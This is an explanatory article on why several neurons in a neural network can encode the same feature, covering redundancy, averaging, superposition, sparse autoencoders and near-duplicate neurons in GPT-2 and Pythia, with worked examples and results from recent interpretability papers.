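# Why Several Neurons Encode the Same Feature: Redundancy, Graded Encoding and Feature Splitting

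## Neurons, features and why several neurons might share one feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what trained neural networks compute internally. Its smallest units of study are neurons, which often don't match features one to one. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, and several neurons often respond to what looks like the same feature. For example, a researcher looking for the neuron that detects French text in a language model may find many. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the general idea to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors discussed how a network can distribute a concept over many units. It is less clear what the extra neurons contribute, which matters to anyone who hopes to remove or edit a feature by changing its neurons.

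### What a neuron computes

Most of the evidence comes from language models of the transformer type. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately, and the neurons are their hidden units. One neuron adds

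w_out · σ(w_in · x + b)

to the residual stream, where x is the state of the stream as it enters the layer, after a rescaling step.

The dot product w_in · x is a single number that is large when x points the same way as the input weight vector w_in. The bias b shifts that number up or down. If b is strongly negative, the result is positive only when x closely matches w_in. The nonlinearity σ then shrinks negative values toward zero. ReLU, the simplest choice, sets them all to zero, while GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function defined by σ(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result is the neuron's activation, and people say the neuron fires when its activation is well above zero. The activation scales the output weights w_out, a vector with as many entries as x, and the layer sums these scaled vectors over all its neurons. The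 output weights therefore determine how the neuron's firing changes the residual stream.

Many newer models use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two input vectors and its activation is σ(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x). This activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The positive side responds roughly to inputs along w_up + w_gate, and the negative side to inputs along w_up − w_gate. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which uses gated models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) therefore treat every gated neuron as two units. Anyone counting the neurons behind a feature first has to decide whether a gated neuron counts as one unit or two.

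### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) require that most humans be able to recognise the property, and they concede that the field has no agreed definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four different things called features: single neurons, directions, elements of a learned dictionary, and components of a circuit. Asking how many neurons share a feature only makes sense if a feature is not itself a neuron, so here the word has to mean a property of the input, which is the older and vaguer sense.

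Researchers usually assume that a network represents properties as directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. The activations of all the neurons in a layer form a vector with one coordinate per neuron. According to the hypothesis, this vector is approximately a sum in which each feature contributes a fixed direction multiplied by the degree to which the feature is present. If the French direction lies along a single axis, one neuron carries the feature, and if it has sizeable coordinates on five axes, five neurons share it. There is some reason to expect single axes, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special in a way that the axes of the residual stream are not. Gurnee and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have long argued over the same range of possibilities in brains, from one cell for one familiar face to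 codes that involve a whole region.

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons in seven language models from the research group EleutherAI's Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found good candidates. Some neurons fire on tokens in French text and are nearly inactive elsewhere. One of them also fires on French names in text that isn't French, so its feature may be closer to "this has to do with France" than to "this text is French". Gurnee and colleagues think nobody can yet prove that a neuron is monosemantic. For a French neuron, a proof would require defining exactly what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

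A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. One neuron in an early layer of the 70-million-parameter model fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated word sequences. Yet across 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who looked only at those 20 would have thought the neuron responded to one narrow feature.

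Superposition is a proposed explanation for such neurons. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions (or neurons), so that the features' directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. One number can represent two features if the network adds 1 when the text is French and subtracts 1 when it is code in the programming language Go. A positive value then means French and a negative value means Go, so a ReLU for each sign reads off the right answer. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the text looks like neither. If each feature is present independently one time in a hundred, that happens one time in ten thousand. This failure is an example of interference, which is a drawback of superposition but a small one when features are rare.

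Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. If one neuron encodes French and another encodes Go, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features and spreads each feature across both neurons. The directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers the original encoding in full. Shi and colleagues therefore use a definition of superposition based on how much the feature directions overlap and whether a decoder can still recover the features, rather than on how individual neurons respond. The example also shows that a feature can occupy several neurons even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

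### Probes, ablations and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a feature from activations. To find French neurons, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained a linear classifier to pick out the French passages. A k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons, so with k = 1 it uses only the single best one. This locates a neuron quickly but is a poor way to count them, because when two neurons carry the same information, adding the second doesn't make the probe more accurate. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sparse probing can miss redundant neurons for this reason, and that listing them all takes repeated rounds of pruning.

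Probes can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use ablation, in which they fix a neuron's activation at a constant and observe what changes. The constant may be zero or the neuron's average over a dataset. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prefer the average for their main experiments because zero, though simpler, can put the network in a state that ordinary text never produces.

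Gurnee and colleagues ablated one French neuron in each of two Pythia models by fixing its activation at zero. In the model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, this raised the prediction loss on French text by 8 per cent on average. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, it raised the loss by 0.2 per cent. The larger model may have other French neurons that compensate for the missing one, but the neuron may also matter less there, or the information may reach later layers through attention. A single ablation can't separate these possibilities.

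Later work on languages has moved from single neurons to sets. *CRANE* (2026) counts a set of neurons as specific to French if disabling it hurts performance in French disproportionately more than in other languages. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) instead measures how often each neuron fires in each language, turns these frequencies into a probability distribution, and computes its entropy, which is low when the firing is concentrated on one or two languages. It keeps the 1 to 5 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, subject to filters for weak activity. In a network with as many neurons as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 1 per cent would be up to about 5,000 neurons for all languages together. A model's "French neurons" can therefore be a large group, though its size depends considerably on the cutoff the researchers choose.

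A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a different sort of instrument. It is a second model, which researchers train on the activations of the first. In the notation of Arora and colleagues its encoder is

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Here x is an activation vector from the network, f is a much longer vector, and g is a nonlinearity such as ReLU that leaves most entries of f at zero. A decoder rebuilds x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, each weighted by its entry in f. An entry of f and its direction together form a latent. A French latent, for example, would be active on French text and almost nowhere else. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts the output of an MLP layer from the layer's input.

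### Why not one larger neuron?

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, to find neurons that fire on the same inputs in every model. These neurons often had near-duplicates in the same model, such as several neurons that fire on the same word. This looked wasteful, and the researchers asked why the model didn't instead have "one neuron with twice the output weight norm".

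Suppose two neurons in one layer have the same input weights and the same bias, and therefore the same activation a on every input. If their output weights are u and v, together they add a·u + a·v = a·(u + v) to the residual stream. One neuron with output weights u + v would add the same vector and leave the other free to encode another feature. This is true even if u and v point in different directions, so the neurons' different downstream effects don't explain why the layer uses two neurons instead of one.

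The argument covers only neurons in the same layer, because a neuron in layer 8 can't replace one in layer 5 if layers 6 and 7 use what the earlier neuron wrote. It also requires the activations to be equal on every input, which is a much stronger condition than being equal on the inputs somebody checked. Gurnee and colleagues listed five possible explanations, ranging from a side effect of the penalty on large weights during training to the averaging of independent errors.

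Before 2024, Neel Nanda, a co-author of both papers led by Gurnee, had included this puzzle in a long list of open problems for newcomers to the field. He asked readers to find a feature that several neurons seem to represent, then ablate some of those neurons to test whether the model still works without them or needs them all. A harder, related problem was to choose a feature in a one-layer model and find every neuron that represents it, so that changing only those neurons would stop the model from detecting the feature.

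Suppose a dozen neurons fire on French text. They may be copies that carry the same information, so that removing one has little effect. They may encode the feature in grades, with some firing at the first hint of French and others only on overwhelming evidence, so that their joint activity tracks how strong or certain the feature is. The feature may have split into separate neurons for French nouns, verbs and names, in which case "French" is just the researcher's label for the group. Or the network may use superposition, in which case each neuron also serves unrelated features and only the combination identifies French.

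More than one of these answers can apply to the same group of neurons, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence against the others. Two neurons can respond the same way to all ordinary French prose but differently to rare inputs, which makes them copies with respect to one feature and polysemantic with respect to others. A neuron for French nouns can also have a near-copy.

### The network's neurons and the autoencoder's latents

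Like a neuron, an SAE latent has an input vector, a bias, a nonlinearity and an output vector. Partly because of this similarity, people confuse the question of how a network's neurons share a feature with the question of how an SAE's latents share it. Neurons are part of the network and carry out its computation, while latents belong to a dictionary fitted afterwards, and another dictionary for the same network may have different latents.

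Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that SAEs trained on the same activations in separate runs learn different sets of features. Researchers also choose the number of latents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that this number is fixed in advance and that an SAE doesn't restrict how similar two latents may be, so several can overlap with no clear line between them. Barez and colleagues count duplicated and split features among the known failure modes of SAEs, and Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one of the network's features among several latents. Finding five French latents in an SAE's dictionary therefore doesn't show, on its own, that the network has five French features.

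Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how often latents match individual neurons, using transcoders rather than SAEs. They counted a match when a latent's reading and writing directions both lined up with those of a single neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a dictionary of 32,000 latents had a match for 78 per cent of the neurons, and one of 256,000 had a match for 93 per cent. Larger dictionaries did not raise that share. In a public dictionary of about 262,000 latents, a matched neuron typically had two latents, one for each sign of its activation, and occasionally a duplicate. One neuron can therefore appear as two or three latents even though nothing in the network has split. The latents also fired only about a third as often as their neurons.

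The rest of the dictionary was less stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the dictionaries from a different random start, about 9,800 of 32,000 latents had a strong match in the other run. In the million-latent dictionary, about 22,000 had one, or roughly 2 per cent. In the smaller dictionary, nearly four fifths of the recurring latents also matched a neuron, compared with a little under half in the larger one.

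These results are part of a wider reassessment of neurons as units of analysis. For several years researchers preferred latents because they considered neurons too polysemantic to interpret. Arora and colleagues tested this preference on the choice between singular and plural verb forms in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that about 200 neurons account for the model's behaviour almost completely, which is as compact as an explanation in terms of SAE latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski, however, found neurons about as easy to interpret as latents at their strongest activations but clearly harder over their full range. They also tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For about three quarters of the phrases, the latent that best detected the phrase also had it as its strongest example, which was almost never true of single neurons.

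## Redundancy: copies, shared information and averaging

The simplest explanation for a dozen French neurons is that they are copies of one another. Researchers call such neurons redundant, but they use the word for at least four findings: two neurons have the same activations, two neurons have the same weights, one neuron's activation can be predicted from those of the others, or several neurons each carry the information needed to answer the same question about the input. A group of neurons may be redundant in one of these senses but not in the others. Most of the evidence on whole layers concerns predictability and shared information, neither of which requires any neuron to have a copy.

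### Four senses of redundancy

Two neurons have matching activations if they respond the same way, or nearly so, to every input in some dataset. This similarity is usually measured by the Pearson correlation, which equals 1 when one neuron's activation is a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. Two neurons have matching weights if they have the same input weights and the same bias. If they are also in the same layer, their activations match on every possible input.

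Two neurons can have similar activations without having similar input weights. Suppose one neuron responds to accented letters and another to short function words such as "le" and "dans". In a dataset of complete French and English articles, both would fire on the French ones, even though their input weights might have nothing in common. A French text message typed without accents would activate only the neuron for function words. Two neurons that are highly correlated on one dataset may therefore be less correlated on another.

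A neuron is predictable from the others if its activation is a function of theirs. In practice, researchers use regression to fit a linear function. Suppose two neurons have independent, equally variable activations a and b, and a third has activation a + b. The third is perfectly predictable from the other two, but its correlation with each is only about 0.71. If it summed a hundred such neurons instead of two, its correlation with each would be 0.1. No neuron in that group is close to a copy of another, yet removing any one of them would lose no information, because adding and subtracting the other activations recovers the missing one.

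Two neurons can carry the same information about a label and still be almost uncorrelated. For example, one neuron might have activation 10 on formal text and 0 on informal text, and another 10 on text about food and 0 on other text, with 1 added to both activations if the text is French. Either neuron alone is enough to tell whether a text is French, since its activation is 1 or 11 for French text and 0 or 10 for other text. If the three properties are independent and each holds for half of all texts, the correlation between the neurons is about 0.01. The neurons are fully redundant about language and otherwise unrelated. (A linear probe on one neuron would not show this, because no single threshold separates 1 and 11 from 0 and 10.) Conversely, two exact copies of a neuron for weekdays are perfectly correlated but carry no information about whether a text is French.

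### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition makes the idea of shared information precise. It starts from mutual information, written I(X;Y), which is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. Let X₁ and X₂ be the activations of two neurons and Y the label. The decomposition splits what the two neurons jointly reveal about the label into four parts:

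I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is the redundant information, which either neuron provides alone. U₁ is the unique information that only the first neuron provides, and U₂ is the unique information that only the second provides. S is the synergistic information, which is available only from both neurons together. Each neuron alone provides its unique information plus the redundant information, so I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁ and I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂.

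Suppose the label is a fair coin flip and both neurons copy it. Each neuron alone provides 1 bit, so R + U₁ = 1 and R + U₂ = 1. Together they still provide only 1 bit, so R + U₁ + U₂ + S = 1. Subtracting the first equation from this one leaves U₂ + S = 0. If no part can be negative, U₂ and S are both zero, and by the same reasoning so is U₁. Therefore R = 1, and the full 1 bit is redundant.

Now suppose the two neurons are independent fair coin flips and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Knowing either neuron alone leaves even odds on the label, so R + U₁ = 0 and R + U₂ = 0, which makes all three parts zero. The two neurons together determine the label, so S = 1. A probe on either neuron alone would find no information about the label, but ablating either one would destroy all the information the pair carries about it.

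The equations settle these two cases, but in general there are three equations for four unknowns, so one part needs a separate definition, and researchers have proposed several that disagree. Suppose the neurons are again independent coin flips and the label is the pair of results, which gives four equally likely classes. The equations then require R to equal S but don't fix their value. One could set R to 0 and give each neuron 1 unique bit, which seems natural for unrelated neurons. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues, 2024) instead sets R to the smaller of the two neurons' individual contributions, which here gives 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit. Under this rule, a large R means that the neurons are about equally informative, but not necessarily about the same thing.

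The decomposition also becomes unmanageable very quickly. Three neurons already need 18 parts, and five need 7,579. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoid both problems by computing two averages that come out the same under every definition. The average degree of redundancy is the sum of what the neurons reveal individually, divided by what they reveal jointly:

r̄ = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X;Y)

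It measures how many single neurons can provide a typical piece of the information. The average degree of vulnerability replaces each term in the sum with what neuron i adds once all the other neurons are known:

v̄ = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y | all other neurons) / I(X;Y)

Vulnerability, v̄, measures how many neurons are individually essential to a typical piece of the information. Two copies of a coin flip have r̄ = 2 and v̄ = 0, and the XOR pair has r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 2. Redundancy and vulnerability are not always opposites, though they look that way with only two neurons. With three, some information may be available from any two neurons but from no single one. That information adds zero to both averages, because no neuron has a copy of it and it survives the loss of any one neuron.

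Gutknecht and colleagues applied these measures to small networks that classify handwritten MNIST digits. Three of the hidden layers had five neurons each, and each activation could take only eight values. Vulnerability fell during training in all three layers in all ten runs. In a further experiment, they silenced one random neuron of a layer at every training step, a form of dropout. This reduced that layer's vulnerability roughly 100-fold and barely changed the network's accuracy. However, redundancy rose only moderately, and only in the first of the three layers. One reading is that dropout protected information mainly by spreading it over combinations of neurons, rather than by giving more neurons a full copy.

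A neuron's own contribution to the vulnerability v̄ predicted fairly well how much accuracy fell when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero (the rank correlation was 0.72). The match can't be perfect because v̄ measures what an ideal decoder could still recover from the remaining neurons, while the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights that may not use that information.

The same work includes an autoencoder for photographs of faces, with layers of up to 2,048 activations. With a middle layer of 128 neurons, vulnerability was about zero in every layer. However, the target was the input image itself. With thousands of activations and a limited set of training images, almost any 2,047 activations will identify the image, so the result is probably weak evidence about how such networks arrange their features.

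### What averaging gains

Two neurons in one layer with matching weights do nothing that one neuron couldn't do. Averaging offers a reason for a looser kind of duplication. Suppose k neurons read the same feature, and neuron i has activation

aᵢ = s + nᵢ

where s is the strength of the feature and nᵢ is an error with mean zero and variance σ². Suppose also that the errors of any two neurons have correlation ρ. If the next layer takes the mean of the k activations, the signal s comes through unchanged. The variance of the error is the sum of k variances and k(k−1) covariances, each covariance being ρσ², divided by k²:

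[kσ² + k(k−1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²(1 + (k−1)ρ) / k

The table gives this variance as a multiple of σ².

| Neurons (k) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.156 | 0.531 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.505 | 1 |

Averaging four neurons with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single neuron's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four neurons cuts the variance only to 0.625 of a single neuron's, and adding more neurons can't bring it below 0.5. Exact copies make the same errors on the same inputs, so their errors have a correlation of 1 and averaging them gains nothing. Averaging therefore can't explain exact copies. If averaging is why several neurons encode the same feature, they should make different errors, which in a single layer means having somewhat different input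 weights or biases. A pair with identical input weights and biases would be evidence against averaging.

The variance σ² has to be a variance across different inputs, because a trained network normally produces the same activations every time it processes the same text. Dropout adds randomness, but only during training. The errors have at least two plausible sources. One is interference from other features. Two French neurons whose input weights overlap with different features will err on different texts, so averaging them will reduce the effect. The other is training. Each neuron starts from random weights and learns from a finite sample in a random order, so its final weights are slightly off. These flaws are fixed after training, but their effect varies from text to text.

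In either case, what counts as noise depends on the chosen signal. If a French neuron fires more strongly on recipes than on legal texts, the difference is noise for detecting French but signal for detecting the topic. The formula applies equally to neurons that share one narrow feature and to neurons that are only related to the same broad label, which is a problem for the experimental evidence.

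### Clones in wide networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, looked for averaging in image classifiers. They wanted to explain why networks already large enough to fit every training example keep improving as they get wider, even though, according to classical statistics, extra parameters should do harm at that point. In their main experiment, they took the last hidden layer of a trained network, kept a random chunk of its neurons, set the others to zero, and measured the error on new images without retraining. They repeated this for 500 random chunks of each size.

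The networks had last hidden layers of 512 or 1,024 neurons. One told odd digits from even ones, and the others sorted small photographs into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset or the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The researchers compared each chunk's error with that of an ensemble of 20 networks of the widest size. For small chunks, the gap between the two errors shrank quickly as the chunk grew. Beyond a critical size, it shrank more slowly, in proportion to the chunk size raised to the power −1/2, so a chunk four times as large had half the gap. In this range, a chunk also did about as well as a full network of the same width trained from scratch.

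The standard deviation of an average of independent measurements also falls with the power −1/2, which is why Doimo and colleagues interpret large chunks as independent estimates of the same features. They call a chunk above the critical size a clone, and they describe three signatures of redundancy that appear together in this range:

- A clone classifies the training images with almost no errors, just as the full layer does.
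- A linear regression from the clone's activations reconstructs the activations of the whole layer almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variance that the regression explains) close to 1.
- The small errors that remain in this reconstruction have almost no correlation from one neuron to the next.

"Noise" in this work therefore means the residuals of a linear regression. When a chunk is below the critical size, the residuals are large and correlated because the chunk lacks some of the features that matter for the task.

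A "clone" here is a group of neurons at or above the critical size, which was about 50 neurons for the digits, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. The 512-neuron layer of the CIFAR-10 network thus contains around five clones of a hundred neurons each, not a hundred features with five identical neurons each. Since any sufficiently large random chunk qualifies, there is no particular way to divide the layer into clones. In the terms used above, Doimo and colleagues found that neurons are predictable from the others and share information about the label, but they did not measure how many neurons match another neuron.

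Clones also appeared only when the networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and fit their training set perfectly. When the researchers trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture without weight decay, the chunks' error no longer followed the −1/2 law and the residuals remained strongly correlated. In one CIFAR-10 network, the correlations between residuals fell until about epoch 160 (the 160th pass through the data), when the full network reached zero training error. The clones reached zero training error over the next 20 epochs. The error on new images fell slightly during those epochs, but most of the decline had come earlier.

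Neither the −1/2 law nor the three signatures appeared on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs. Doimo and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with up to 8,192 neurons in the last layer, four times the usual number. Even the widest version misclassified about 8 per cent of its training images, and a chunk of 4,096 neurons couldn't reconstruct the other half of the layer. If a task is hard enough, 8,192 neurons may be too few for clones to form. Language models also make errors in predicting their training text, so these results give little reason to expect clones in them.

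The −1/2 law alone is fairly weak evidence for averaging, because it isn't clear in advance whether classification error should follow the variance of an average, which falls as 1/k, or its standard deviation, which falls as 1/√k. Doimo and colleagues mention earlier theoretical and experimental work in which error fell as 1/k in networks without weight decay, and suggest that weight decay might explain the difference. The successful reconstruction seems to me a firmer result than the exponent.

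### Redundant for which task?

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) also kept random subsets of the last hidden layer of networks trained on ImageNet, including ResNet50. (The first author is Vedant Nanda, not the Neel Nanda who posed the open problems about shared features.) Their ResNet50 result seems at first to contradict the ImageNet result, but they tested the subsets on other, mostly easier tasks and trained a new linear probe for each subset. They measure redundancy as the share of neurons that one can drop at random while the probe keeps, on average, at least 90 per cent of the accuracy reached with the full layer. The table gives this share for four of their networks.

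| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

In ResNet50, about 205 random neurons are enough for CIFAR-10, while Flowers, which has 102 classes, needs about 1,640. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more neurons. This can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 has nearly as many classes as Flowers but needs far fewer neurons. Pets, with 37 classes, also needs no more than CIFAR-10.

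The contrast between CIFAR-10 and Flowers is strong evidence that the spare neurons are not copies. If the 90 per cent of neurons that are unnecessary for CIFAR-10 were copies of the remaining 10 per cent, they would be unnecessary for any task, including Flowers. The extra neurons must carry information that helps to tell flowers apart and that a random tenth of the layer lacks. So a claim that a layer is "90 per cent redundant" is incomplete without the task and the acceptable loss of accuracy.

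This also resolves most of the apparent conflict with Doimo and colleagues. They found that, on ImageNet, part of a layer couldn't do the full layer's original task with the original output weights. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler task and a new probe, and found that part of a layer could often do most of that task.

Once a random subset contains more than about 20 per cent of the neurons, it performs about as well as the same number of top principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Random subsets of neurons also do clearly better than projections of the layer onto the same number of random directions, which fits the idea that the nonlinearity makes neuron axes special. The layer's width also matters. In a ResNet50 with only eight neurons in its last layer, a probe needs more than 90 per cent of them.

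Dropout, however, made almost no difference at any strength from 0.1 to 0.8. Gutknecht and colleagues found a hundredfold effect on vulnerability, but they measured something else and used layers of five neurons. A layer of 2,048 neurons may have so much shared information that dropout can't add much.

The measure allows a subset to lose 10 per cent of accuracy, and Nanda and colleagues found that the losses fell mainly on a few classes. A subset can therefore score well overall and still lack what the network needs to recognise particular classes, so average accuracy does not show whether a specific feature has a backup.

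### Language models and complex features

*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) reports that 85 per cent of the neurons in the language model BERT and 92 per cent of those in XLNet can be removed without any loss of accuracy on a range of language tasks. The paper uses "neurons" to mean the coordinates of the residual stream, 768 at each of 13 levels (9,984 in total), rather than MLP units.

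Dalvi and colleagues recorded each coordinate's value on about 44,000 tokens and grouped coordinates whose values were correlated, whether positively or negatively. They then kept one random coordinate from each group and trained classifiers on the reduced set. The result depends on how strong a correlation is required for grouping. At the setting that produced the 85 and 92 per cent, an average correlation of about 0.3 was enough. At that level, one coordinate accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance of the other, so most members of a group can't be copies in any ordinary sense. The experiment does show that a varied sample of about 1,500 coordinates contains enough information for these tasks.

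With a much stricter setting, about 95 per cent of the groups contained only coordinates from the same level or neighbouring ones. The architecture probably explains some of this, because layers add to the residual stream, so a coordinate tends to resemble itself one level later.

Dalvi and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of coordinates that preserves 97 per cent of the performance on each task. In BERT, labelling words with their parts of speech took 290 coordinates, and dividing sentences into phrases took 750. Deciding whether two questions mean the same thing took only 10, but for this task they had first fine-tuned the model, which may have concentrated the relevant information in a few coordinates. They conclude that at least 92 per cent of the coordinates are redundant for any given task, but they explicitly count irrelevant coordinates as redundant. A coordinate that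 tracks the day of the week, for example, is irrelevant to finding verbs even if it doesn't duplicate any other coordinate.

Among the word-level tasks, the more complex ones generally needed more coordinates. Similarly, simple properties were available at more of BERT's levels than complicated ones. For some word-level tasks, as many as 11 of the 13 levels were each nearly as good as all of them together, but no single level was that good for a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

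Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, examined this more directly in a ResNet50. They used a learned dictionary to extract 10,000 features from its last hidden layer, so their features are directions, not neurons. They then measured how well a linear probe could read each feature from every earlier layer. They scored a feature as simple if it was readable from many layers, and complex if it became readable only near the end. Simple features included sky, grass and watermarks, and the most complex included whiskers and insect legs.

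This definition makes complex features less redundant across layers, so that part of the finding is true by construction. Fel and colleagues also report that their score correlates with an earlier measure of complexity, based on how far one can merge neurons before too much changes. This suggests complex features have fewer spare neurons as well as fewer spare layers. If so, redundancy in a network is uneven, and results about its simplest and most common features may not hold for the rest.

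### Shared information without copies

Most of these experiments show that a random subset of neurons is enough for some task, but this doesn't establish that the features in the subset have copies elsewhere in the layer. For example, every neuron in a layer of 1,001 could detect a different property of an image, and each property could agree with a yes/no label 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others once the label is given. A majority vote among 101 random neurons would then get the label right about 98 per cent of the time. The other 900 neurons would be nearly superfluous for the task, even though no two neurons in the layer detect the same feature. This is also averaging, but the shared signal is the label, and the differences between the neurons' features act as the noise.

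Ramesh and colleagues give good reason to think that real data are like this. They split images into parts before any training, for example by keeping only certain spatial frequencies, and trained a separate network on each part. A network trained on a band of high frequencies classified more than 65 per cent of new images correctly, even though the ImageNet photographs were unrecognisable to the human eye when reduced to that band. Other frequency bands did about as well, and even randomly chosen bands with less than a fifth of the images' total power were informative. They also divided images along their principal components, which are uncorrelated by construction. Most of these parts carried some information about the label, though the components with the least variance carried much less.

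Their partial information decomposition of CIFAR-10 showed a great deal of redundant and synergistic information between such parts, and little unique information outside the leading components. These figures are rough, because the calculation treats images and labels as jointly Gaussian, which Ramesh and colleagues admit could be a poor approximation, and counts equally informative parts as redundant. The classification results don't depend on either assumption. Several frequency bands of a photograph are enough to name the object, even though the bands are not copies of each other. A network whose neurons each responded to a different band would therefore pass a random-subset test without any duplicate neurons.

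The objection is weaker against the reconstruction result of Doimo and colleagues. Their clones predicted both the label and the other neurons' activations, so the information they shared was about the features themselves. But neurons can share this information without being copies of each other. The activations in the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network lay close to a surface of only about 12 dimensions, though the layer had 512 neurons. If every neuron responds to its own mixture of a small number of underlying quantities, a large enough chunk of neurons will determine the rest, even if no two neurons match. The reconstruction measure also gives more weight to neurons whose activations vary more. A rare or weak feature contributes little variance, so a chunk could lose it and still have an R² close to 1.

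Some neurons may still be true copies. Doimo and colleagues cite theoretical work on networks with one wide hidden layer, where the best solutions, given unlimited training data, have several neurons for each key feature. A test of whole layers can't distinguish such a network from one whose neurons all differ but encode overlapping information. Telling them apart requires comparing individual neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they found near-duplicates in GPT-2.

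## Near-duplicate neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues came across the near-duplicates in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* while matching neurons between separately trained models.

### Matching neurons across five models

The networks came from Stanford CRFM (2021), a research centre that trained five small and five medium models with the GPT-2 architecture from different random seeds. It released each model with more than 600 checkpoints (versions saved during training). A medium model has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 in total.

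Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset. They took one model as the reference, computed the Pearson correlation of each of its neurons with every neuron in the other four, and kept the best match in each model. Storing the activations of just two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they computed the correlations from running sums instead.

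A high correlation is not enough to show that two neurons match. The best of 98,304 candidates will look fairly similar by chance, and two layers may contain the same information without having any neurons in common. The researchers therefore multiplied the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. This keeps the layer's information but mixes its neurons. They then searched the mixed activations for the best match in the same way. The excess correlation of a neuron is

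average over the four models of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a mixed one)

A neuron's excess correlation is the average correlation of its best matches minus the baseline average. If these are 0.85 and 0.30, the excess is 0.55. In the medium GPT-2 reference model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) exceeded 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons universal, though they concede that the threshold is arbitrary. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, but 4.2 per cent in the small GPT-2 model. That is roughly 1,530 neurons, more than in the medium model.

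Universal neurons tend to have large weights and a strongly negative bias. They are inactive on most tokens and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single feature. The count of 1,253 universal neurons includes duplicates, so the number of distinct features is smaller. For example, if the reference model has five neurons for one word and each of the other models has at least one, all five can count as universal.

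### Neurons for words, letters and the start of a text

Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests to sort the universal neurons into families. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example by whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label explains. In the most common family, each neuron responds to a single word or piece of a word. These neurons are mostly in the first two layers, and many have several near-duplicates in the same model. The researchers also found universal neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, with several neurons for some letters. Each fires most strongly on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens beginning with it. Another 105 neurons fire on the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that precedes the text.

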